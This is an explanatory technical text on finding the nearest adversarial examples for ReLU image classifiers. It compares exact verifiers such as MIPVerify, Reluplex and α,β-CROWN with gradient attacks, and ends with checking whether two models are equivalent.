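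The relaxation allows every point (z, y) in a triangle around the graph of the ReLU, with corners at (−0.6, 0), (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). Tjeng and colleagues prove that this is the smallest convex region that contains the graph if nothing more is known about z, so a better choice of constraints for this one unit would not help. The solver has to split the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1, each of which describes the unit exactly.

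Even with a bad relaxation, the distance to the nearest relaxed solution is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest real one, because relaxing adds solutions and removes none. *Branch and bound* uses this bound to rule out many patterns at once. The solver keeps the closest real example found so far and a list of open subproblems. Each subproblem fixes some of the a's and relaxes the rest. If a subproblem's nearest relaxed solution is farther away than the closest real example found so far, the solver discards the subproblem and all the patterns in it. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem by fixing another a.

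#### A real search

MIPVerify, the software that Tjeng and colleagues released, comes with a worked example that includes the solver's log. The data point is an MNIST image of a 7, the target class is 9, and the distance is L1. The solver has 60 a's to decide for this network. As in the one-input example, the first relaxed solution is at distance zero.

| Time | Closest example found | Proven lower bound |
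|---|---|---|
| Start | 32.47 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 6.03 | 0 |
| 15 seconds | 5.36 | 0.34 |
| 39 seconds | 4.6419 | 1.95 |
| 60 seconds | 4.6419 | 3.21 |
| 73 seconds | 4.6419 | 4.6419 |

The solver found the nearest 9 after 39 seconds and spent another 34 seconds proving that none was closer. It examined 22,057 subproblems, although there were more than 10¹⁸ possible patterns. Stopping it early would still have given an interval containing the distance to the nearest 9.

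At the solution, the scores for 7 and 9 are equal, which is the tie at the decision boundary. Requiring the 9 to win by at least 0.001 moves the solution out slightly, from 4.6419 to 4.6433. Under L∞ the nearest 9 is at distance 0.0461, and finding it took about 56 seconds with no limit on the distance. With a budget of 0.05, the solver found an example in about 3 seconds. With a budget of 0.03, it took 0.4 seconds to establish that there was none. (All these times leave out the work of computing l and u, because the software had stored them from an earlier run.)

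### Why the bounds matter so much

A unit is always on in the search region if l ≥ 0 and always off if u ≤ 0. In either case it is *stable* and needs no variable a. In the one-input example with ε = 0.05, z lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so the unit is always off, the margin is 0.8 − x, and there are no cases to split. For an unstable unit, tighter bounds improve the relaxation by shrinking the triangle.

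The fastest way to get bounds is *interval arithmetic*, which computes a unit's lowest and highest possible z from the lowest and highest possible value of each input. The bounds are exact for the first layer, because the pixels can vary independently, but they get looser in later layers, whose inputs all depend on the same pixels. Suppose two units both output x, with x between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 1. Solving a linear program for each bound takes these dependencies into account, but it is slower.

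Tjeng and colleagues combine a fast and a slower way of computing bounds in what they call progressive tightening. They first bound each unit by interval arithmetic and stop if those bounds prove that the unit is stable. They use the slower calculation only for the remaining units. They bound the class scores the same way. A class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score can't be the model's answer, so the solver can leave it out.

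They removed their choices one at a time to see how much each contributed. They tested each version on the any-error problem at ε = 0.1, using an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units trained to be robust. Times are average seconds per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
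| Bounds for all valid images instead of the search region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| Same size for l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

The third version computes a single set of bounds that holds for every possible image. Because it can reuse these bounds, its figures exclude the initial hour spent computing them. But the bounds are much looser, so the solver has to examine far more cases.

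The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, as several earlier encodings did. This makes the total time more than a thousand times longer. In the one-input example, the bounds −0.6 and 0.4 would become −0.6 and 0.6, and the relaxation at x = 0 would then allow y = 0.25 instead of 0.2. The effect builds up in a deep network, probably because the linear programs for later layers use the relaxed constraints of earlier ones. That would also explain why most of the extra time was spent computing bounds.

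With the full method, an average of 121 of the 4,804 units were unstable, and the solver never had to split for more than 95% of the images. A second network with the same design, but trained with PGD adversarial training, had an average of 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds per image. The number of unstable units predicts solving time much better than the total number of units does.

But tighter bounds don't always save time overall. The MIPVerify example compares three ways to compute bounds for the picture of the 7. Computing the bounds and then running the search took 173 seconds with interval arithmetic, 48 with linear programs, and 327 with a mixed-integer program for each bound. These times are for one image on one network, but they show the trade-off. The loosest bounds left too much work for the search, while the tightest took longer to compute than they saved.

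### Reluplex: splitting as late as possible

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), published some months before Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, took a different approach. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains, an ordinary constraint solver treats each ReLU as an either/or choice and may try every combination. Reluplex delays the choice as long as possible.

Reluplex builds on the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable and repairs the values one by one until all are within their bounds. A repair may push another variable out of bounds, which then needs its own repair. Reluplex treats the input z and the output y of each unit as separate variables, and temporarily allows y to differ from max(0, z). When it finds a unit where they differ, it changes one of the two variables to match the other and continues.

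On the one-input example, with the requirement that the margin be zero or less, a run can go as follows:

1. Start at x = 0, where z = −0.1, y = 0 and the margin is 0.8, which is too high.
2. Raise y to 0.145, which brings the margin down to 0. Now y doesn't match z.
3. Set z to 0.145 as well. This moves x to −0.245, and y has to rise to 0.190 to keep the margin at 0. Again y doesn't match z.
4. Set z to 0.190, which moves x to −0.290. The next repair moves it to −0.298.

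The repairs approach the true boundary at −0.3 but never reach it. Reluplex counts the repairs to each unit and splits the unit into its two cases when the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Here, one split finishes the search, because the off case contains no error and the on case is linear, so simplex solves it exactly. In a small example from Katz and colleagues, one repair was enough, so Reluplex never had to split.

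Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search. For example, once it deduces that z is at least 3, it can fix the unit as on, as *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to fix the state of all the others. They tested Reluplex on networks with 300 ReLU units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. For the properties they checked, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69.

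When a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, the current case is impossible and Reluplex backtracks, sometimes by several splits at once. If the contradiction follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, the last three didn't contribute to it, so Reluplex can undo them together.

In its first tests, Reluplex did much better than Gurobi, the commercial solver that Tjeng and colleagues later used. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries, while Gurobi solved three quickly and ran out of time on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split. But with tight bounds on every unit, Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to find minimum distortions under L∞ on small MNIST networks two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex did.

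### Binary search over the distance

A mixed-integer solver can minimise the distance directly. Reluplex can only check whether any error exists within a given distance, so Carlini and colleagues use the binary search described earlier to find the distance to the nearest error to within 0.001.

The search could start from any adversarial example, but Carlini and colleagues start from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack, because each solver call takes a lot of computation and a closer starting point means fewer calls. The attack, which uses gradient search, supplies the first upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The solver then lowers this bound or proves that it can't be lowered by much.

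In the one-input example, suppose an attack with a lucky start has run to the edge of the region and returned x = −0.5. The solver first checks for an error within distance 0.25 and finds none, so the minimum distortion is more than 0.25. It then finds an error within 0.375, another within 0.3125, and none within 0.28125. After at most nine checks, the interval around 0.3 is shorter than 0.001.

Each halving costs the same however long the interval is, so the starting distance matters only through its logarithm. On the ordinary network in their experiments, the attack's examples were at an average distance of 0.063 under L∞ and 7.55 under L1. From those distances the search takes up to 6 and 13 rounds. Their L1 searches were slower for another reason as well. Reluplex had no way to express an absolute value, so they wrote it with a ReLU:

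|v| = ReLU(2v) − v.

This is correct (for v = −3 it gives 0 + 3), but it adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels to a network that had only 72. Under L1, only 6 of the 90 searches on this network finished, compared with 38 under L∞.

When a search ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues reported the closest example it had found, whose distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. The next section covers how far the attack's examples were from the nearest ones in the searches that finished.

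### Branch and bound with linear bounds

Linear programs give good bounds, but solving one for each subproblem is slow, and they are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). *Linear bound propagation* bounds the margin with less computation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced the version called CROWN to prove a lower bound on the minimum distortion without search.

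CROWN replaces each unstable unit with two straight lines, one above the graph of the ReLU and one below:

α·z ≤ y ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

(This α has nothing to do with the step size of PGD.) The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from before. CROWN then works backwards from the margin. If the margin falls as y rises, the worst case is a large y, so it substitutes the upper line. If the margin rises with y, it substitutes the lower line. This leaves a lower bound that is linear in the outputs of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the substitution there until only the pixels are left:

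margin(x) ≥ w·x + k, for every x in the region.

The lowest value of such a linear function within an L∞ distance of ε from x0 is w·x0 + k − ε·Σ|w_i|. Moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight reaches this value, as in the fast gradient sign method for a linear model. Here, however, the linear function is a guaranteed bound on the network, not just an approximation near x0.

In the one-input example the margin contains −5.5y, so CROWN uses the upper line: y ≤ 0.4(z + 0.6) = 0.2 − 0.4x. Substituting this gives

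m(x) ≥ 0.8 − x − 5.5(0.2 − 0.4x) = −0.3 + 1.2x,

which can be as low as −0.9 at x = −0.5. That proves nothing. But the lines depend on l and u, which get tighter when the region shrinks. With ε = 0.25 the same calculation gives m(x) ≥ 0.3875 + 0.65x, which is never less than 0.225. So the first check in the binary search above needs no splitting at all.

#### The search

When the first bound isn't good enough, a complete verifier splits the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure that became the core of α,β-CROWN, now one of the leading verifiers:

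1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the region contains no error.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and split the region into the inputs for which it is on and those for which it is off.
3. Compute a new bound for each part and discard every part whose bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining parts again, until none is left or a counterexample turns up.

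The procedure must end, because once every unstable unit is fixed on or off, the network is linear and the verifier can find its exact minimum. In the example with ε = 0.5, one split is enough. The off part has the bound 0.8 − x ≥ 0.3, so the verifier discards it. The on part has the bound 1.35 + 4.5x, which is lowest at x = −0.5, and running the network on that input confirms a margin of −0.9.

A margin compares the original class with only one other class, so the verifier must check each wrong class that could win. Looking for a proof makes little sense if a quick attack can find an error. In some of their tests, Wang and colleagues ran the verifier only on images that a 200-step PGD attack had failed to break.

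#### What α and β do

The name α,β-CROWN refers to two sets of numbers that the verifier adjusts to improve its bounds. The α's are the slopes of the lower lines. An example is h(x) = x + 2·ReLU(−x − 0.1), with x again between −0.5 and 0.5. With α = 0, the lower line is y ≥ 0 and the bound is h ≥ −0.5. With α = 1, the lower line is y ≥ z and the bound is h ≥ −0.7. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is h ≥ −0.1, which is the true minimum.

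The β's account for the splits. Fixing a unit as on replaces its output y with z and also rules out all the inputs for which z would be negative. Plain CROWN doesn't use this restriction, because it always minimises over the whole region. Suppose a network has two inputs, s and t, each between −1 and 1, and the bound on its margin is 2s − t + 2. The lowest value is −1, at s = −1 and t = 1. But if the search has fixed a unit with z = s − t as on, then s must be at least t, so this input shouldn't count.

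The remedy is to subtract β·z from the bound, with β zero or positive. For inputs that belong to this part of the search, z isn't negative, so the subtraction can only lower the bound, and the bound stays valid. For inputs that don't belong, z is negative and the subtraction raises it. With β = 1 the bound becomes 2s − t + 2 − (s − t) = s + 2, which is at least 1, and the verifier can discard this part. (For a unit that the search has fixed as off, the verifier adds β·z instead.)

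The verifier also uses gradients, finding good values for the α's and β's by gradient ascent on the bound. Stopping early leaves the bound looser but still correct, because *any* α from 0 to 1 and *any* β from 0 upwards gives a valid bound. The verifier then has to split more often, but stopping early never makes it accept a false proof. In contrast, gradient ascent on the loss may miss an adversarial example if it stops too early.

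The β's are also needed for completeness. Some combinations of on and off are impossible, since no input produces them. Plain CROWN can't rule these out without a linear-programming solver. With β's, the bound for an impossible part can rise without limit, which shows that the part is empty.

#### Many cheap bounds instead of a few expensive ones

Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α's and β's, their bound equals that of the linear program, for the same l and u. β-CROWN can improve on that bound because it also adjusts the calculation of l and u, which the linear program takes as given. In practice, most of the advantage comes from speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, a verifier based on linear programs took an average of 2,368 seconds per problem, with about 1,000 subproblems each, and failed to finish 36% of the problems within an hour. β-CROWN took 118 seconds and failed on 3%, although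 it went through about 208,000 subproblems. The linear-program verifier therefore spent more than two seconds on each subproblem, while β-CROWN spent less than a thousandth of a second. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because β-CROWN ran on a GPU and used a better rule for choosing which unit to split.

The choice of which unit to split matters a lot, because a bad split near the start doubles the work without making either half easier. A common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the unit with the best estimate. Filtered smart branching uses these estimates only to make a shortlist, then tries out each split on the list before picking one. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try out two splits in a row, but only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work.

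In one version of their method, they score a split by how many other units it makes stable. If it stabilizes p units in one half and q in the other, the score is pq / (p + q + 1). Stabilizing 9 and 1 scores about 0.8, while stabilizing 5 and 5 scores about 2.3. The score favors even splits because the search has to finish both halves, and an easy half helps little if the other is as hard as before. Their lookahead solved up to 57% more problems than the existing rules. They tested it in both α,β-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

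The methods now overlap a good deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also uses *cutting planes*, which are extra constraints that every real input satisfies but some of the relaxation's impossible outputs don't. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program and gets the bounds l and u from linear bound propagation.

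## How far from the true nearest example does gradient search stop, and why?

A gradient search gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion. Measuring how loose that bound is requires running an exact solver on the same images and comparing the two distances. Most comparisons use small networks, where the solver has a fair chance of finishing.

### Distances compared with proven minima

Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST test images and searched for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 90 searches per network and distance metric. Their network had three layers of 24 ReLU units and 97% accuracy. They ran the same searches on a version of it adversarially trained with PGD. They began each search with a Carlini–Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to look for a closer example.

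| Network and distance | Searches | Attack's mean distance | Solver's mean distance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 that finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L∞ | All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 that finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | All 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 that finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |
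| Adversarially trained, L1 | All 90 | 8.19 | 8.13 | 4.5% |

The last column averages the gaps of the individual searches, so it can differ from the gap between the two mean distances. Under L∞, the nearest example was about 12% closer than the one the attack found. The paper's conclusion gives a gap of up to 13%, perhaps because it divides by the nearest example's distance instead of the attack's. If the nearest example is 11.6% closer than the attack's, the attack's is 13% farther away than the nearest. The solver finds each distance only to within 0.001, which is almost 3% of 0.038, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

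On the ordinary network, the attack's examples were at a mean distance of 0.042 in the 38 searches that finished, while the mean for the other 52 works out at 0.078. The 12% gap therefore describes the cases with close examples, and the gap for the rest is unknown. The 6% gap for all 90 searches isn't a better estimate, because it includes the 52 unfinished searches. Their best examples were only about 2% closer than the attack's on average, and more time could have widened this gap but not narrowed it. The adversarially trained network gives firmer evidence because 81 of its 90 searches finished, and its mean gap was again 11.6%.

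Individual cases also varied widely around the averages. In many, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, even on a network this small.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) found smaller gaps in a larger comparison. They used about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine networks per dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran six attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, plus random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of the seven methods found. They then used MIPVerify to compute the exact L∞ distance to the nearest one. The closest example found by the seven methods was on average 4.1% farther away than the true nearest one on MNIST, and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10.

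Part of the difference from the 12% probably comes from Marro and Lombardi's design. They used seven methods, so one could succeed where another failed. They also accepted any wrong class, so a poor result for one class did no harm if the search did well on the nearest class. They spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand, which few people testing a model will do, although a faster group of settings did about as well (4.7% and 2.0%). They too left out the cases that the solver didn't settle, which were about 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

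If the overshoot is predictable, it can be corrected. For example, if an attack always stopped exactly 10% too far out, dividing its distance by 1.1 would give the true distance. A straight line fitted to the paper's data predicts the exact distance from the attack's distance very well, with an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a corrected distance is only an estimate, and may lie on either side of the true minimum. The attack's own distance is an upper bound, because it comes with an example that anyone can check.

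### A test of adversarial training

An exact distance can also show whether a defence works or merely makes adversarial examples harder to find. Carlini and colleagues compared their two networks on the 35 searches that had finished on both. Adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion under L∞ from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also writes that the distance improved "by 423%", but a factor of 4.2 is a rise of about 320%.)

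The attack alone would have suggested almost the same factor, since its mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18. But it could not have ruled out that the trained network still had closer examples and that training had only made the search miss them. The solver ruled this out for these 35 cases. Adversarial training increased the mean distance overall, but in seven of the cases it moved the nearest example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

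### Vulnerable images that the search misses

Often we only need to know whether an adversarial example exists within ε, not how far away the nearest one is. Overshooting the minimum distance slightly then changes the answer only when that distance is just under ε. At ε = 0.1, an attack that always stopped 12% too far out would miss only the images whose minimum distortion is between about 0.089 and 0.1.

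Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their solver on the same test images to count how often PGD misses an existing adversarial example. They compared the *adversarial error*, the share of images that the model gets wrong either unchanged or after some change within ε. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the solver got a definite answer for all 10,000 test images, and the exact adversarial error was 4.38%. PGD found 4.11%, so it missed 27 images. The model already got 1.89% of the images wrong unchanged, so PGD missed 11% of those that a change within ε could turn from right to wrong. The last column of the table gives the share PGD missed for every network they tested. This share is a minimum for networks where the solver could not get a definite answer for every image.

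| Network | Training | ε | Error with no change | Error found by PGD | Proven range of the true error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Relaxation | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Relaxation | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Relaxation | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
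| MNIST, small convolutional | Relaxation | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Relaxation | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7% or more |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Relaxation | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% or more |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3% or more |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
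| MNIST, one hidden layer | Relaxation | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28% or more |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Relaxation | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15% or more |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Relaxation | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18% or more |

"Relaxation" means that training lowered a provable upper bound on the loss, computed from a relaxation of the network. The share in the seventh row is 3%, but it would be about 50% if every image the solver left undecided were vulnerable.

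PGD's miss rate rose from 11% to 43% as ε grew across the four small convolutional networks trained with a relaxation. These networks have the same design, but each was trained for a different ε, so the rise reflects both the larger ε and the different training.

Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and ran PGD from a single random start on each to see which ones it missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to x0, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. Their explanation is that when the nearest example is at the edge of the ball, the ball has little room for adversarial inputs, so fewer starting points lead to one. More starts should therefore find some of the examples that PGD missed.

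They conclude from this that someone could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit. The network would look robust against PGD at the advertised ε but still be vulnerable at that distance.

### Which of the two bounds is loose?

For larger networks the exact distance is usually unknown, but we can still compare the attack's upper bound on it with a proven lower bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, using the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU unit separately, the triangle from the previous section. They solved linear programs to bound every unit, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

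On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distance PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower bound. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the bound, and on MNIST networks trained with a relaxation it was less than 1.5 times. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, because each lower bound took so much computation. The slow relaxation was only slightly better than a quick approximation of it, so Salman and colleagues describe a barrier that faster or cleverer methods of the same kind can't cross. Branch and bound isn't subject to this barrier, because it also splits units.

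The factor of 1.5 to 5 separates a lower bound from the attack's distance, and the true minimum could lie anywhere between them. For small networks, the exact results suggest it is usually much closer to the attack's distance. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from relaxations averaged less than half the true L∞ minimum on small MNIST networks, while the attacks in the comparisons above were off by 2% to 13%.

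The attack isn't always more accurate than the relaxation, though. Salman and colleagues also measured adversarial error on networks that had undergone relaxation training, for which the solver could find the exact value. On the network trained for ε = 0.1, PGD found 13.39%, the true value was 14.45% and the relaxation's upper bound was 17.24%. On the one trained for ε = 0.3, PGD found 57.29%, the true value was 59.85% and the upper bound was 60.17%, so the relaxation was off by 0.3 percentage points and PGD by 2.6. That network got 39% of unaltered digits wrong, so it had little practical use, but it shows that the relaxation's bound can be tight when a network is trained to make it tight.

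### Local minima and flat losses

Carlini and colleagues examined the cases where the attack had done badly. The gradient at the start had led the search away from the nearest example, and the search had then settled in a local minimum farther out. When they moved the starting point a small step towards the nearest example, the same attack found it, but choosing that step requires already knowing where the nearest example is. Random steps hardly helped, perhaps because in 784 dimensions a random step typically covers only about 1/√784 of its length, or 4%, in any given direction.

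If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it also tended to do badly on that image for the others. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the nearest examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the ones the attack found. Searching over all nine wrong classes is therefore less likely to find a close example than nine independent attempts would be.

Mądry's team conjectured that gradient methods won't find much better maxima than PGD does. Carlini and colleagues read their average of 12% as support for this. The large individual gaps are also consistent with the conjecture, which allowed for isolated better points, but a search for the nearest example has to find those points.

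Probably no fast search can avoid all such failures. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε is NP-complete, even when any wrong class will do. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most researchers believe none exists. The proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, so it doesn't show how often trained networks are this hard to search.

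A search can also stop where the loss is so flat that the gradient is almost zero. Cross-entropy goes flat when the model's scores are far apart. *AttackBench* scores each attack from 0% to 100% by how close its distances come to the smallest that any tested attack found. On ImageNet under L∞, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97% and another only 39.1%. *AttackBench* doesn't trace the gap to a bug, but notes that the better version uses the ratio loss by default and the worse one uses cross-entropy. The loss is therefore the likely cause, although the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

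Nearly all the attacks at the top of its ranking rescale the gradient so that step length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. This keeps the search moving where the loss is nearly flat, provided the direction is still right. The first-placed attacks also all take shorter steps as the search goes on, which helps them settle close to the decision boundary.

### Gradients that a defence hides

Because of local minima, gradient search typically stops a few per cent farther away than the true nearest example, and sometimes 40% farther. A defence that disrupts the gradient can make a model look robust when it has almost no robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways this happens and a fix to the attack for each.

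*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Moving a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is, even though moving the pixel to 0.46 would change the network's input. The attacker can fix this by keeping the rounding in the forward pass but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The rounding has to stay in the forward pass because, when Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that shattered the gradient in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely against some defences.

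*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that act randomly, such as by altering the image differently each time. A gradient computed for one alteration may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over several random draws and follows the average.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from very long computations. For example, a defence may run an optimisation to clean up each image before classifying it, and sending a gradient back through hundreds of steps can make it vanishingly small or extremely large. The attacker can instead write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the clean-up leaves unchanged, and search over z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the clean-up.

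Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their papers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the whole model, but none gave a proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence, and kept within the distance its paper specified, cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven. Some of the papers combined their method with adversarial training, and these figures are for the method alone. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. The one from Mądry's team kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15%.

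Certain results should make a tester suspect that the gradients are at fault:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that can't see the gradients does better than one that can.
- Some images survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger ε doesn't lead to more successes.

Each of these is impossible or nearly impossible if the attack is working properly. For instance, with no limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. A model can pass all five tests and still have closer examples than the attack found, as the small networks of Carlini and colleagues did.

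Faulty or badly configured code can produce the same symptoms. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and one well-known attack found examples for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the distance. One software library ran Auto-PGD with five random starts, where the original used one. Extra starts usually help when computing time is plentiful, but under a limit of 2,000 passes through the network, they used up the passes before the attack could try smaller distances, and its score under L1 fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

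### Do the results carry over to larger networks?

The largest network in Tjeng and colleagues' comparison is a residual network for CIFAR-10, with 107,496 ReLU units. The solver settled all but 0.31% of its test images, and PGD's miss rate of at least 18% is within the range for the small networks, so size alone doesn't seem to change how often PGD misses. But the training that made this network easy to verify also made it misclassify 73% of unaltered images, so it isn't very representative of the networks people use.

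With ordinary training, even small networks can make the solver run out of time. Salman and colleagues gave it an hour per image on an MNIST network with only 200 ReLU units, at ε = 0.05. PGD and the solver both found an adversarial error of 53.37%, but the solver could prove only that the true error was at most 94.04%, which left about two images in five undecided.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing defences on small networks. A defence that can't protect a large model will probably fail on a small one too, where a solver can find the failure. Success on a small network doesn't guarantee success on a large one, however. The solver must also be able to represent the defence, which in practice rules out many defences that hide gradients through randomness or long inner computations.

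For large networks with ordinary training, the remaining option is to compare attacks with one another. *AttackBench* does this on networks such as ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack reached as the reference. The best L∞ attacks score 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, but these scores don't mean that the attacks stop 2.4% or 0.8% too far out. The score compares the areas under two curves of robust accuracy against ε. If we count only the images that the model gets right, and cap every distance at the largest reference distance, it amounts to

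score = 1 − (mean excess distance) / (largest reference distance − mean reference distance).

Suppose the reference distances average 0.04 and an attack always stops 12% too far out, so its mean excess is 0.0048. The attack scores about 99% if the most robust image has a reference distance of 0.4, but about 76% if that distance is 0.06. A few very robust images can therefore make every attack look close to perfect.

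The reference example may also be farther away than the true nearest one. No attack scored 100%, so each missed some closer examples that others found, and all of them may have missed even closer ones. On Marro and Lombardi's networks, the closest result from seven methods was on average 2% to 4% above the true minimum. Nobody has computed the exact minimum for a ResNet-50, so the gap there is unknown.

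## How is the nearest disagreement between two models found?

People usually compare two models because one is a changed version of the other. The change may be pruning, quantisation, retraining or *distillation*, which trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*). People also compare models to choose between ones of similar accuracy, or to find out whether a supposedly new model derives from someone else's (*DiffGAN*, 2024).

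Test sets reveal little about where a model and its compressed copy differ. Tian and colleagues compared networks with copies quantised to 8 bits per weight. One MNIST network disagreed with its copy on only 5 of the 10,000 test images, and a CIFAR-10 network disagreed with its copy on 62 of 10,000. But when they altered images on which an original and its compressed copy agreed, they found a disagreement from every starting image, across 21 pairs of models.

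### Two kinds of equivalence

Let F(x) and G(x) be the lists of class scores that models f and g compute for x. The two main definitions of equivalence on a region are:

- **Top-1 equivalence.** As before, f and g choose the same class for every x in the region.
- **Output equivalence within τ.** ‖F(x) − G(x)‖ < τ for every x in the region. Under L∞, this means that no class's score differs by τ or more.

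Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz (2020) call top-1 equivalence "one-hot equivalence" in *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions*. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) call it "argmax equivalence" in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) mention that some papers call equivalence "approximate conformance".

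Neither property implies the other. Take τ = 0.5 and two images that could each be a 4 or a 9:

| | Scores of f for "4" and "9" | Scores of g for "4" and "9" | Largest difference | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6.1 and 6.0 | 6.0 and 6.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Image 2 | 7.1 and 5.8 | 9.1 and 3.8 | 2.0 | Yes |

The models disagree on image 1 even though their outputs differ by well under τ, and they agree on image 2 even though their outputs are far apart. Output equivalence within τ under L∞ implies Top-1 equivalence if f's best class leads every other class by at least 2τ throughout the region. In the other model, that class's score can be lower by less than τ and any other score can be higher by less than τ, so the best class stays the same.

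Output equivalence suits models whose output is a quantity, such as a steering angle. For classifiers, whether it holds depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all of g's scores never changes its answers but can easily break output equivalence. Eleftheriadis and colleagues had to use tolerances as large as 5 and 10 for their classifiers, because nothing constrained the scores of two networks to the same range.

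If a pruned model is Top-1 equivalent to the original, and a quantised version of the pruned model is Top-1 equivalent to the pruned one, then the quantised version is also Top-1 equivalent to the original. Output equivalence may not carry over in this way, because the differences can add up. Two steps that each move a score by 0.4 are both within τ = 0.5, but together they can move it by 0.8.

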